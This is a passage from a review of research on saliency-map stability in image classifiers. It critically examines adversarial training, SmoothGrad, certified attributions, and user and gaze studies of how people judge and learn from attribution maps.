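Some of this improvement may come from the maps becoming emptier. Adversarial training concentrated the attribution scores on fewer pixels. SSIM is close to 1 wherever both maps are almost blank, because only the two small constants in its formula remain. A map with a few bright points on a blank background could therefore have a high SSIM even if some of those points moved.

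By contrast, adversarial training made output-side stability (ROS) worse in all six comparisons, which covered plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the three image collections. Smoothing recovered part of the loss, but the naturally trained models still had the best ROS scores in the main results. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, because the maps can fluctuate even when the model's output hardly changes.

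Steadier outputs could also explain the deterioration in ROS, which has the change in the logits as its denominator. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its output steady, so it may well shrink that denominator. If a model's logits all became half as large, its ROS would double, even though its gradient maps would look the same after rescaling. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio, so it is unclear how much of the deterioration comes from less stable maps and how much from steadier outputs.

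The sizes of the differences are also hard to interpret, because the published numbers may be logarithms. An ImageNette input has about 150,000 values, so if every attribution score changed by 10%, the numerator of ROS would be about 39. If the naturally trained model's ROS of 2.74 were a raw value, the logits would then have to move by about 14, which is implausibly far for a small perturbation. If the numbers are natural logarithms, the gap of 2.09 between the first two Fashion-MNIST models means that one is about eight times as unstable as the other.

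Another experiment by Bhusal and colleagues suggests that small gaps between scores mean little. They tried a simple average in place of the Gaussian filter, which normally gives the central cell more weight. With the filter width they describe, the Gaussian weights on ImageNette are almost equal, so the two filters do practically the same thing. Yet the resulting models had ROS scores of 2.77 and 2.52 for plain gradients. That difference may be due to chance variation between training runs, and it is larger than the difference between natural and adversarial training on the same images (2.74 and 2.88).

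### Ratings from 65 graduate students

For the user study, Bhusal and colleagues recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Participants saw 60 plain gradient maps, one from each of the three models for each of ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. The maps appeared in random order, and participants did not know which model each came from.

They rated two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statement about sufficiency was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision. The other was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

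| | Natural training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Input-side stability (SSIM) | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| ROS, Fashion-MNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| ROS, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
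| Concentration of scores (Gini index), Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Concentration of scores (Gini index), CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Students rated the naturally trained models' maps about one point lower than the others. They rated the smoothed maps modestly higher than the unsmoothed maps from adversarially trained models for sufficiency, but only 0.06 points higher for trust.

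The statistical tests are less informative than their tiny p-values suggest. In an analysis of variance with three groups, the p-value equals $(1+2f/\nu)^{-\nu/2}$, where $f$ is the test statistic and $\nu$ is the number of ratings minus three. The published values for both sufficiency and trust fit $\nu=837$, or 280 ratings per model. But 65 people who each rated 20 maps per model should have produced 1,300 ratings per model, and Bhusal and colleagues do not explain the difference. The test also treats all ratings as independent, although each person gave many. The large gap between natural and adversarial training would probably still be statistically significant in a better analysis, but a trust difference of 0.06 is too small to matter much even if it is real.

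Input-side stability (SSIM) rose in the same order as the students' ratings, but output-side stability (ROS) was best for the model they rated worst. This does not establish SSIM as a good predictor of ratings, because an arbitrary score would have a one in six chance of ranking three models in the same order.

The researchers never showed students how a map changed when the image changed, so the students' ratings must reflect features visible in a single map, most obviously noise and sparsity. They called the naturally trained models' maps "too noisy" and the adversarially trained models' maps "sharper but incomplete", and praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better.

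Students preferred the smoothed maps to the unsmoothed adversarial ones by 0.34 points in sufficiency. Sparsity cannot explain this preference, because the two kinds of map were almost equally sparse. The models were also about equally accurate, which makes this comparison the better test of whether people prefer steadier maps. But smoothing also made the maps look more coherent, and people may like coherent maps whether or not they are stable.

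Better faithfulness doesn't convincingly explain the ratings either. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with a version of the deletion test in which larger scores mean more faithful maps. On Fashion-MNIST, plain gradients scored 0.22 with natural training, 0.21 with adversarial training, and 0.23 with adversarial training and smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24. Ratings rose most between natural and adversarial training, but faithfulness fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

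No task tested whether participants understood the models. For the sufficiency statement, participants judged whether they could understand a decision from the map, and the experiments by Baer and colleagues and by Shymanski and colleagues showed that such judgements can be quite unreliable. Students who found a map sufficient might still have been unable to predict how the model would classify a slightly different shirt.

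The trust ratings are more worrying, because trust rose by about a point while ordinary accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. People placed more trust in models that made roughly twice as many mistakes. Participants judged individual classifications, so more trust would still be reasonable if the model had classified those images correctly. The adversarially trained models also resisted attacks much better, with 67.7% accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images against 9.5% for the naturally trained model. But a gradient map doesn't show a model's accuracy on ordinary or attacked images, so the ratings are not evidence that people had noticed either.

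A future study could avoid much of this problem, because models with steadier maps are not always less accurate. In experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues, a higher learning rate made ResNet50's maps steadier and also raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. Researchers could select models that are equally accurate but differ in the stability of their maps, then ask people to predict the models' decisions or find their errors.

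### Are robust models easier to interpret?

Researchers have said for years that models trained to resist adversarial attacks have more interpretable gradients. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks with a penalty on large gradients and found that the resulting maps looked smoother and more intuitive. Adversarial training made the maps look only slightly better. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) made a stronger case for adversarial training, with pictures in which the trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice, while the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise.

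Later work offered explanations for the difference. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) links robustness to how closely a saliency map resembles the image itself. The link is strict for linear models but weaker for neural networks. A map that closely resembles the image looks sensible, but it may not tell people anything about the model that they could not have guessed from the image alone.

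Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, give a reason a steadier gradient might also be more informative. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular to a decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one label to another. Moving the image in that direction is the quickest way to reach the boundary. They show that if the gradient changes slowly enough between the image and the nearest boundary, it must point in nearly the same direction at both. A stable map can then show which small change would alter the label, whereas an unstable gradient may reflect a boundary that isn't nearby.

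This is a better argument for stability than the appearance of the maps, but the three researchers only compared the highlighted areas with boxes drawn around the objects. They did not test whether people could use the information. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had already noted that claims about robust models and human vision rested mostly on visualisations. In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) called the earlier evidence anecdotal and computed scores for sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity instead. They concluded that robust models were more interpretable, but they did not ask people to interpret the models either.

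The few early human tests provide limited support. In the 2017 paper's pilot study, 11 people judged altered images of digits, not saliency maps. They were more likely to see the intended wrong digit when the attack had targeted a network trained with the gradient penalty. This suggests that such a network's mistakes are easier to understand, but the study did not include an adversarially trained model.

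Han and colleagues had six radiologists rate gradient maps for 100 images from each of three collections, on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it). The maps came from three models, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training. One of the adversarially trained models had separate settings for ordinary and attacked images in its batch normalisation, the part of the network that rescales its internal signals.

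| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with separate settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI scans | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The model with separate settings received higher ratings and still detected disease about as well as the ordinary one. Training with random noise instead of attacks produced lower-rated maps. One radiologist gave the chest X-ray maps average ratings of 1.14 and 1.35 for models trained with weaker and stronger noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

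Radiologists know where a disease should appear, so their ratings are good evidence that these maps highlighted medically relevant areas. The ratings do not show that the maps were faithful to the model or would improve a diagnosis, which Han and colleagues leave as an open question. Even the best average rating, 2.69, falls between "doubtful" and "definite partial" agreement on the study's scale.

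*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) objectively tested how well people understood individual units in a network from example images rather than attribution maps. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the examples were synthetic images generated from the network, people did significantly better with an adversarially trained ResNet50 than with an ordinary one. But real photographs helped far more than synthetic images for every model, including the robust one. Adversarial training can therefore improve what people learn from an explanation, though another type of explanation may help them much more.

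A robust model also does not necessarily classify images as people do, even if its maps look natural. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to which pairs of robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images generated for its pairs. The design partly explains that average, because every choice had to match one of the two models.

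The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers played no part in generating the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not test saliency maps, but their finding makes it risky to assume that a model whose map follows a dog's outline recognises dogs as people do. The students who trusted a classification because its map matched the object may have made that assumption.

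## Averaging away noise in saliency maps

Bhusal and colleagues made gradient maps more stable by retraining the classifier, in one version with smoothing inside the network, so the people in their study rated maps of different models. SmoothGrad changes only how the map is calculated, so a study can compare its maps with plain gradient maps of the same classifier. If people learn more from the SmoothGrad maps, the maps must be the reason.

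### How SmoothGrad works

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They reasoned that the gradient at any one point is less meaningful than the average of the gradients around it.

To estimate that average, SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps pixel by pixel:

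$$\hat e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(x+\varepsilon_j).$$

The noise $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got the best results when its standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Researchers still use similar settings, for example in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025).

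A function from Yeh and colleagues makes a good small example. It has two features, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is larger, and $m$ is the whole-number part of $a-b$:

$$F(a,b)=\begin{cases}a-\dfrac{m}{2} & \text{if } m \text{ is even,}\\[6pt] b+\dfrac{m+1}{2} & \text{if } m \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

At the point (20, 11.9), $m$ is 8, the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), as if only $a$ mattered. At (20, 12.1), $m$ is 7, the score is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), as if only $b$ mattered. The table shows SmoothGrad applied to both points with four noisy copies.

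| Noise added to $a$ and $b$ | Copy of (20, 11.9) | Gradient | Copy of (20, 12.1) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.4 | (20.3, 11.5) | (1, 0) | (20.3, 11.7) | (1, 0) |
| −0.4, 0.3 | (19.6, 12.2) | (0, 1) | (19.6, 12.4) | (0, 1) |
| 0.9, −0.5 | (20.9, 11.4) | (0, 1) | (20.9, 11.6) | (0, 1) |
| −0.2, −0.6 | (19.8, 11.3) | (1, 0) | (19.8, 11.5) | (1, 0) |
| Average | | (0.5, 0.5) | | (0.5, 0.5) |

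The plain gradient reverses between the two points, but the averaged gradient stays the same. Four random copies would rarely balance this evenly, so SmoothGrad needs dozens.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images themselves, without testing other people, and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They left open whether the speckle in a plain gradient map is meaningless or whether the network depends on scattered pixels, in which case averaging would remove true information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats this as uncertain eight years later.

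SmoothGrad also adds some noise to the saliency map. The random noise it applies to copies of the image can push pixel values outside the valid range, for instance beyond pure white, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range copies.

### Effects on sensitivity and faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues proved a limit on the maximum sensitivity of an averaged map, which is the largest change in the map within a given radius. If $w(x,z)$ is the weight that the average gives to a neighbour $z$, then

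$$S_{\max}^{\text{smooth}}(x)\le\int S_{\max}(z)\,w(x,z)\,dz .$$

Shifting the image slightly shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the averaged map is the average of the changes in the individual maps. Changes in opposite directions cancel, and even if none do, the average change cannot exceed the average of the largest possible changes in the individual maps.

The limit holds if the weights depend only on the difference between $x$ and $z$, as they do with SmoothGrad's noise. But it compares the averaged map with the plain maps of the whole neighbourhood, not with the plain map at $x$. If the plain map is unusually stable at $x$ compared with the rest of the neighbourhood, SmoothGrad could therefore make it less stable. The proof also assumes an exact average, but in practice an average over 50 random copies varies a little each time.

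For faithfulness, they use a score called infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot e(x)-[F(x)-F(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input that researchers consider meaningful, such as removing a square patch. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the score change the attribution predicts and the actual change, so lower is better.

Averaging makes the attribution more faithful to large changes but less faithful to tiny ones. In the example, raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the score from 16 to 18. The averaged gradient correctly predicts this rise of 2, while the plain gradient at the starting point predicts no change, a squared error of 4. But if $b$ rises by only 0.05, the score stays at 16, which only the plain gradient predicts correctly.

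Yeh and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which averaging is sure to lower infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}^{\text{smooth}}(x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \text{INFD}(z)\,w(x,z)\,dz .$$

$C_1$ is small when the model responds to the change $I$ in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, but the individual attributions predict that response badly. $C_2$ is the share of the attributions' squared error that remains after averaging. It never exceeds 1, and it is small when some attributions overestimate the response and others underestimate it.

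If the fraction in front of the integral is below 1, the averaged map has lower infidelity than the plain maps around it do on average. The theorem allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, but the limit is useful only when $C_1$ is below 0.25, because otherwise the denominator isn't positive. With $C_1=0.04$, the denominator is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if averaging cancels more than 40% of the squared error.

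Measurements are needed to tell whether a real network meets these conditions. Yeh and colleagues averaged their scores over 50 images from each collection. They rescaled all maps to the same length before computing sensitivity, so that maps could not look more stable just because they were fainter.

| Images and type of map | Maximum sensitivity, plain | Maximum sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
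|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, gradient times pixel value | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times pixel value | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times pixel value | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They conclude that SmoothGrad improved both scores for every method and image collection, but the sensitivity of these CIFAR-10 maps did not change, and infidelity on ImageNet barely did. As they increased the noise on the handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then rose. With enough averaging, every image gets nearly the same map, which is stable but gives no information about the individual image.

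### Guessing whether a model used the picture or the caption

Yeh and colleagues also ran a test with 16 people. Each image had a photograph of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the photograph and another on the caption, and participants had to work out from an attribution map which half a model had used.

They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad (about 15 and 16 of 32 answers). Guessing would give 50%. SmoothGrad reduced infidelity in this test from 0.55 to 0.38, but people could not use the improvement. They reached 88% with an attribution that the researchers optimised for lowest infidelity when either half of the image changed. That attribution was built around the same two halves that people had to choose between, so this result may not carry over to ordinary images.

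The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from smoothing. A larger test with the same kind of images, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), was just as discouraging. Its 50 participants saw maps made with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and 52% of their answers were right. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

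### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed responses from the 723 who passed their attention and comprehension checks. Participants had to learn how an image classifier behaved and then predict its output for new images.

Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, so they could not read the answers from the maps and had to learn a pattern that carried over to new cases. Stable explanations are supposed to support this kind of understanding.

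The experiment covered three classifiers:

- One told huskies from wolves but had learned to do so from the background, such as snow or grass.
- Another separated leaves from two plant families that have similar shapes, so it had to use fine details such as veins and edges.
- The third was a ResNet50 that often confused two ImageNet classes, red foxes and kit foxes.

The classifier was wrong on half of the husky and wolf images and half of the fox images, so someone who just named the animal correctly would have matched its answers only half the time.

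For each classifier, six groups of about 30 people saw maps from different attribution methods, and a seventh saw no maps. An eighth group, the control, saw uninformative maps, which highlighted the eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. This control tests whether people do better simply because a heatmap makes them pay more attention.

The researchers' utility score divides a group's accuracy by the accuracy of people without maps. If $K$ is the number of training images seen so far,

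$$U_K=\frac{\text{accuracy with maps after } K \text{ images}}{\text{accuracy without maps after } K \text{ images}}.$$

The overall score matches the average, over the three sessions, of accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. On huskies and wolves, for example, people with SmoothGrad had accuracies of 68.7%, 75.3% and 78.0%, and people without maps had 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.23, 1.14 and 1.24, which average 1.20. The table also gives each group's average accuracy.

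| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (61.6%) | 1.00 (75.2%) | 1.00 (59.9%) |
| Uninformative | 0.95 (58.6%) | 1.02 (76.7%) | 0.94 (56.1%) |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 (65.6%) | 1.13 (84.8%) | 1.00 (60.0%) |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 (74.0%) | 1.13 (85.0%) | 0.93 (55.6%) |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient only on huskies and wolves, by about 8 percentage points overall, or fewer than two of the 21 test images. The lead was 15 points in the first session and 5 in the third. The smoothed maps may have helped people find the pattern sooner rather than understand it better in the end, but with 30 people per group, these changes could be due to chance.

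SmoothGrad's overall lead is also uncertain. On huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad was significantly better than no maps (p = 0.034) and the plain gradient was not, but this does not show that the two differed significantly from each other, and Colin and colleagues report no direct test between them. They call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one significantly better than no maps on both the animals and the leaves. However, Grad-CAM has a higher average utility score across those two tasks.

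No method significantly helped people predict the classifier that confused the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that knowing where to look is not enough when the highlighted parts of two classes look too much alike. By a computer score for visual similarity, the highlighted areas were generally more alike for foxes than for the other images, which supports this overall. But similarity alone doesn't determine whether a map is useful, since Integrated Gradients significantly helped people with the leaves even though its highlighted areas were as similar as any for the foxes (0.411, against 0.378 to 0.410).

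The researchers measured the maps' faithfulness and complexity and the visual similarity of the classes, but not the maps' stability, so the study offers only indirect evidence about stability. SmoothGrad usually produces steadier maps than the plain gradient, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that this is not guaranteed for every classifier. If SmoothGrad's maps were steadier for all three classifiers in this study, the extra stability helped with at most one of them.

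### Steadier maps or simpler pictures

Averaging makes a map visually simpler as well as steadier, and simplicity may be what helped people with the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from its size as a JPEG, since an image with less detail compresses to a smaller file. Across the methods, simpler maps correlated strongly with usefulness on the huskies and wolves, but the relationship was inconclusive on the leaves.

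According to a more specific explanation in the appendix to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a map should be about as coarse as the feature the classifier uses. A plain gradient shows a large feature, such as a snowy background, as scattered specks, so people may not realise that the whole area matters. SmoothGrad joins the specks together. The leaf classifier used narrow veins and edges, which plain gradients already showed clearly, so averaging could do little to improve the maps.

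This fits the results better than stability does, because it explains why smoothing helped with one classifier and not another, and why Grad-CAM's coarse blobs did so well on backgrounds. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and Grad-CAM was only slightly behind on the leaves, where its blobs should have been a serious handicap. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues supports it only weakly, since SmoothGrad's small advantage in exposing the dog classifier that relied on backgrounds was not significant.

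Another experiment gives the simplicity explanation less support. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, had about 3,200 online workers play a guessing game. The software revealed a photograph's highest-scoring pixels first, and workers tried to name the dish or animal from as few pixels as possible. On a scale where 1 is best, SmoothGrad scored 0.425 and plain gradients 0.396 for food, but for animals SmoothGrad scored slightly lower, at 0.592 against 0.608. Grad-CAM was well ahead on both, at 0.639 and 0.752. If averaging had joined scattered pixels into shapes that people could recognise, SmoothGrad should have beaten plain gradients both times. But the game measures how well people recognise the object, and a map could score badly while still showing that a classifier relies on the background.

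*The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) found that applying SmoothGrad to plain gradients raised their score from 0.241 to 0.514 on an automated measure of how learnable saliency maps are. This agrees with the simplicity explanation, but the measure doesn't involve people.

For a direct test, researchers could blur finished gradient maps, which would make them look simpler without averaging over noisy copies of the image. If people learned as much from blurred maps as from SmoothGrad maps, the averaging would not be needed. Blurring would probably also make the maps somewhat more stable, so the researchers would have to measure stability and choose a blur that kept the maps clearly less stable than SmoothGrad maps.

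### Stable explanations and what-if questions

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that removing local detail can help people, though the study used neither images nor SmoothGrad. It compared attributions that were as faithful as possible with attributions that were completely stable between nearby cases and as faithful as that stability allowed. One of the models had a steady trend with small wiggles on top, much like the two-feature function above. The faithful attributions followed the wiggles, and the stable ones followed only the trend.

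Participants treated imaginary aliens using the attribution, which was presented as advice from an "alien researcher". In one task, they decided whether a patient's risk score would go up or down after a measurement changed. In another, they judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. Each person studied ten examples with the right answers and then answered 30 questions.

Stable attributions were better than faithful ones for the what-if task, but their advantage was significant only among the better-performing half of each group. Faithful attributions were significantly better for spotting the forbidden trait, both among all participants and in the better-performing half. This makes sense because a trend across many patients does not show whether the doctor used the trait for a particular patient.

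The experiment was small, with a median of ten people per group after comprehension checks. The researchers also deliberately included test questions on which simulated users had done well only with the type of attribution the researchers expected to perform best. The results show that stability can help with a suitable task and model, but not how often that happens in practice. They also match the mathematics of averaging, which preserves the trend needed to answer a what-if question about a sizeable change but removes details that a question about a single decision can depend on.

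### Certified attributions

SmoothGrad usually makes maps steadier but does not guarantee a steadier map for any particular image. Certified attributions also add noise, but use it to obtain a guarantee. An early version, Sparsified SmoothGrad (2019), guaranteed a minimum overlap between the top-$k$ pixels in an image's map and those in the map of any sufficiently similar image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to individual pixels.

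Their method labels the top-scoring pixels in each map, up to a chosen percentage, as important and the rest as unimportant. It does this for many noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel gets each label. If a label's share of the copies is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, the method certifies that label for the pixel. Otherwise, it leaves the pixel undecided.

Certified labels stay the same for any change to the image whose total length is below

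$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Because the method relies on random samples, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses in advance.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.75. Then $R\approx0.25\times0.674\approx0.17$. This covers a change of up to 17% of the full range in one colour value of one pixel. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture, however, each value can change by only about a tenth of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The random changes of 8 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues made to every pixel would be about 70 times too large. Certified maps may often remain stable under such changes, but these settings would not guarantee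 it.

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers and evaluated them with automated scores for robustness, location and faithfulness. These scores do not measure whether people learn more from certified maps. A certificate guarantees only that the pixel labels are stable, so a method that highlighted the centre of every image would have all its pixels certified.

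The undecided pixels might be the most useful part for a human reader, because they show where the explanation is unreliable. A radiologist could give less weight to a highlight that disappears under slight noise. But people might mistake undecided areas for unimportant ones and overlook something the classifier used. An experiment could use Colin and colleagues' task, in which people predict a classifier's answers, to compare certified maps with ordinary maps from the same method.

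## Stability scores against human attention and human judgement

Experiments in which people learn to predict a classifier's outputs take a lot of time and money. Some researchers have instead compared attribution scores with human data that is easier to collect, such as where people look in a photograph or how they rate a map. These comparisons can show whether stable maps match what people expect to see, but a map can match people's expectations without helping them understand how the model works.

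### Stability and gaze

In *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) asked whether a stability score could replace a comparison with human attention. They used 50 photographs from SALICON, a collection that records where 60 people looked in each picture. The viewers explored each picture freely for five seconds, moving a mouse to bring parts of it into sharp focus, and did not judge anything. SALICON uses the mouse movements as a substitute for eye movements.

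The attribution maps came from Grad-CAM and two related methods, all applied to a ResNet50. The Feature Explanation Method (FEM) marks where the network's last convolutional layer responds unusually strongly. MLFEM combines FEM maps from 16 blocks of the network.

For each of four kinds of distortion, the researchers made 2,000 altered copies of the photographs. They computed the local Lipschitz estimate for the maps and used two measures of how well the maps matched human gaze. One was the ordinary pixel-by-pixel correlation between a map and the gaze map. The other, called similarity, treats both maps as distributions that add up to 1 and sums the smaller value at each pixel, so identical maps score 1.

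The table shows how the Lipschitz estimate correlated with these two gaze measures, in that order, for copies that kept their predicted class.

| Distortion | FEM | MLFEM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.55, 0.75 |
| Blur | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.74, 0.87 | 0.48, 0.67 |
| Brightness | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.30 | −0.01, 0.20 |
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.78 | 0.23, 0.54 |

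Zhukov and colleagues conclude that the stability score agrees with the gaze measures, except under brightness changes, and can be used when no gaze data exist. But a higher Lipschitz estimate means a less stable map, so the positive correlations, taken at face value, mean that less stable maps matched human gaze better.

A positive correlation between the Lipschitz estimate and a map's match with human gaze probably doesn't show that stability affects the match, because both numbers can depend on the strength of the distortion. Suppose stronger noise doubles the change in the image from 100 to 200 units, while the change in the map grows only from 10 to 12, since two maps can differ only so much. The Lipschitz estimate, which here is the change in the map divided by the change in the image, then falls from 0.10 to 0.06. If the noise also hides part of the object, the map's correlation with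 gaze might fall from 0.40 to 0.35. The two numbers would then correlate positively even if stability had no effect on how well a map matches gaze. A fairer test would compare maps at the same noise level.

The distortions were also far larger than those in most stability research. The strongest noise changed pixel values by up to about 200 on a 0-to-255 scale, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues changed them by 8.

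### A stable map that explains nothing

*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included all three researchers, avoided much of this problem. The team again used 50 SALICON photographs but kept the total change to each image roughly as small as switching one pixel from white to black. They tested seven attribution methods and, for comparison, a fixed blob in the centre of every image.

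| Map | Lipschitz estimate (lower means more stable) | Correlation with gaze | Similarity to gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| MLFEM | 1.86 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| FEM | 6.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fixed central blob | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

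Among the seven real methods, the more stable ones tended to match gaze slightly less well. The rank correlation between stability and agreement with gaze was −0.29 for one gaze measure and −0.50 for the other. Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.53 and 0.25), and with seven methods the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient in this test, although averaging should make maps steadier. The researchers averaged the maps from only ten noisy copies of each image, so the random noise may have changed the maps more than the tiny changes to the images did.

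The central blob is perfectly stable, and it correlated with gaze better than five of the seven real methods, although it came last on similarity. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, so the blob often covers what people look at. But it would be the same for any classifier, including a broken one, so nobody could learn anything about a model from it.

### Plausibility and understanding

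A map that matches human gaze is plausible, meaning it shows what people would expect a model to use, but it is faithful only if the model does use it. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for saliency methods, also lists measures of agreement with human understanding separately from measures of faithfulness.

Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that if a model is biased, a faithful explanation of it will probably look implausible to people. For example, one classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map would highlight the snow, while most people would look at the animal. A researcher who chose maps by their agreement with human gaze would therefore prefer one that hid the model's reliance on the background.

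A plausible map can also leave out what someone wants to know. MLFEM agreed best with gaze, but FEM and MLFEM produce the same map for every class. Someone who wanted to know why a model answered "wolf" and not "husky" would get the same map for both answers.

Scores for human agreement also depend on the attribution method used. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reverses the approach of the gaze studies by scoring participants' click locations against a model's heatmaps. For the same clicks, one image model scored 0.80 with heatmaps from a method called RISE but 0.69 with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The scores differed even though the brightest points of the HSIC maps usually lay in high-scoring areas of the RISE maps. The two methods' rankings of six models had a correlation of 0.71, which was not significant (p = 0.11).

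Another problem with ratings is that people also respond to how a map looks. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) showed 200 people Grad-CAM maps for photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the object in the image. The researchers compared the ratings with attention masks, which they made by having ten other people per image outline the areas that best represented the object.

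Ratings correlated only moderately with how closely the maps matched these masks (r = 0.43). Nobody gave any map fewer than 3 points, although several matched the masks very poorly. Those maps highlighted only one animal in pictures that showed more than one.

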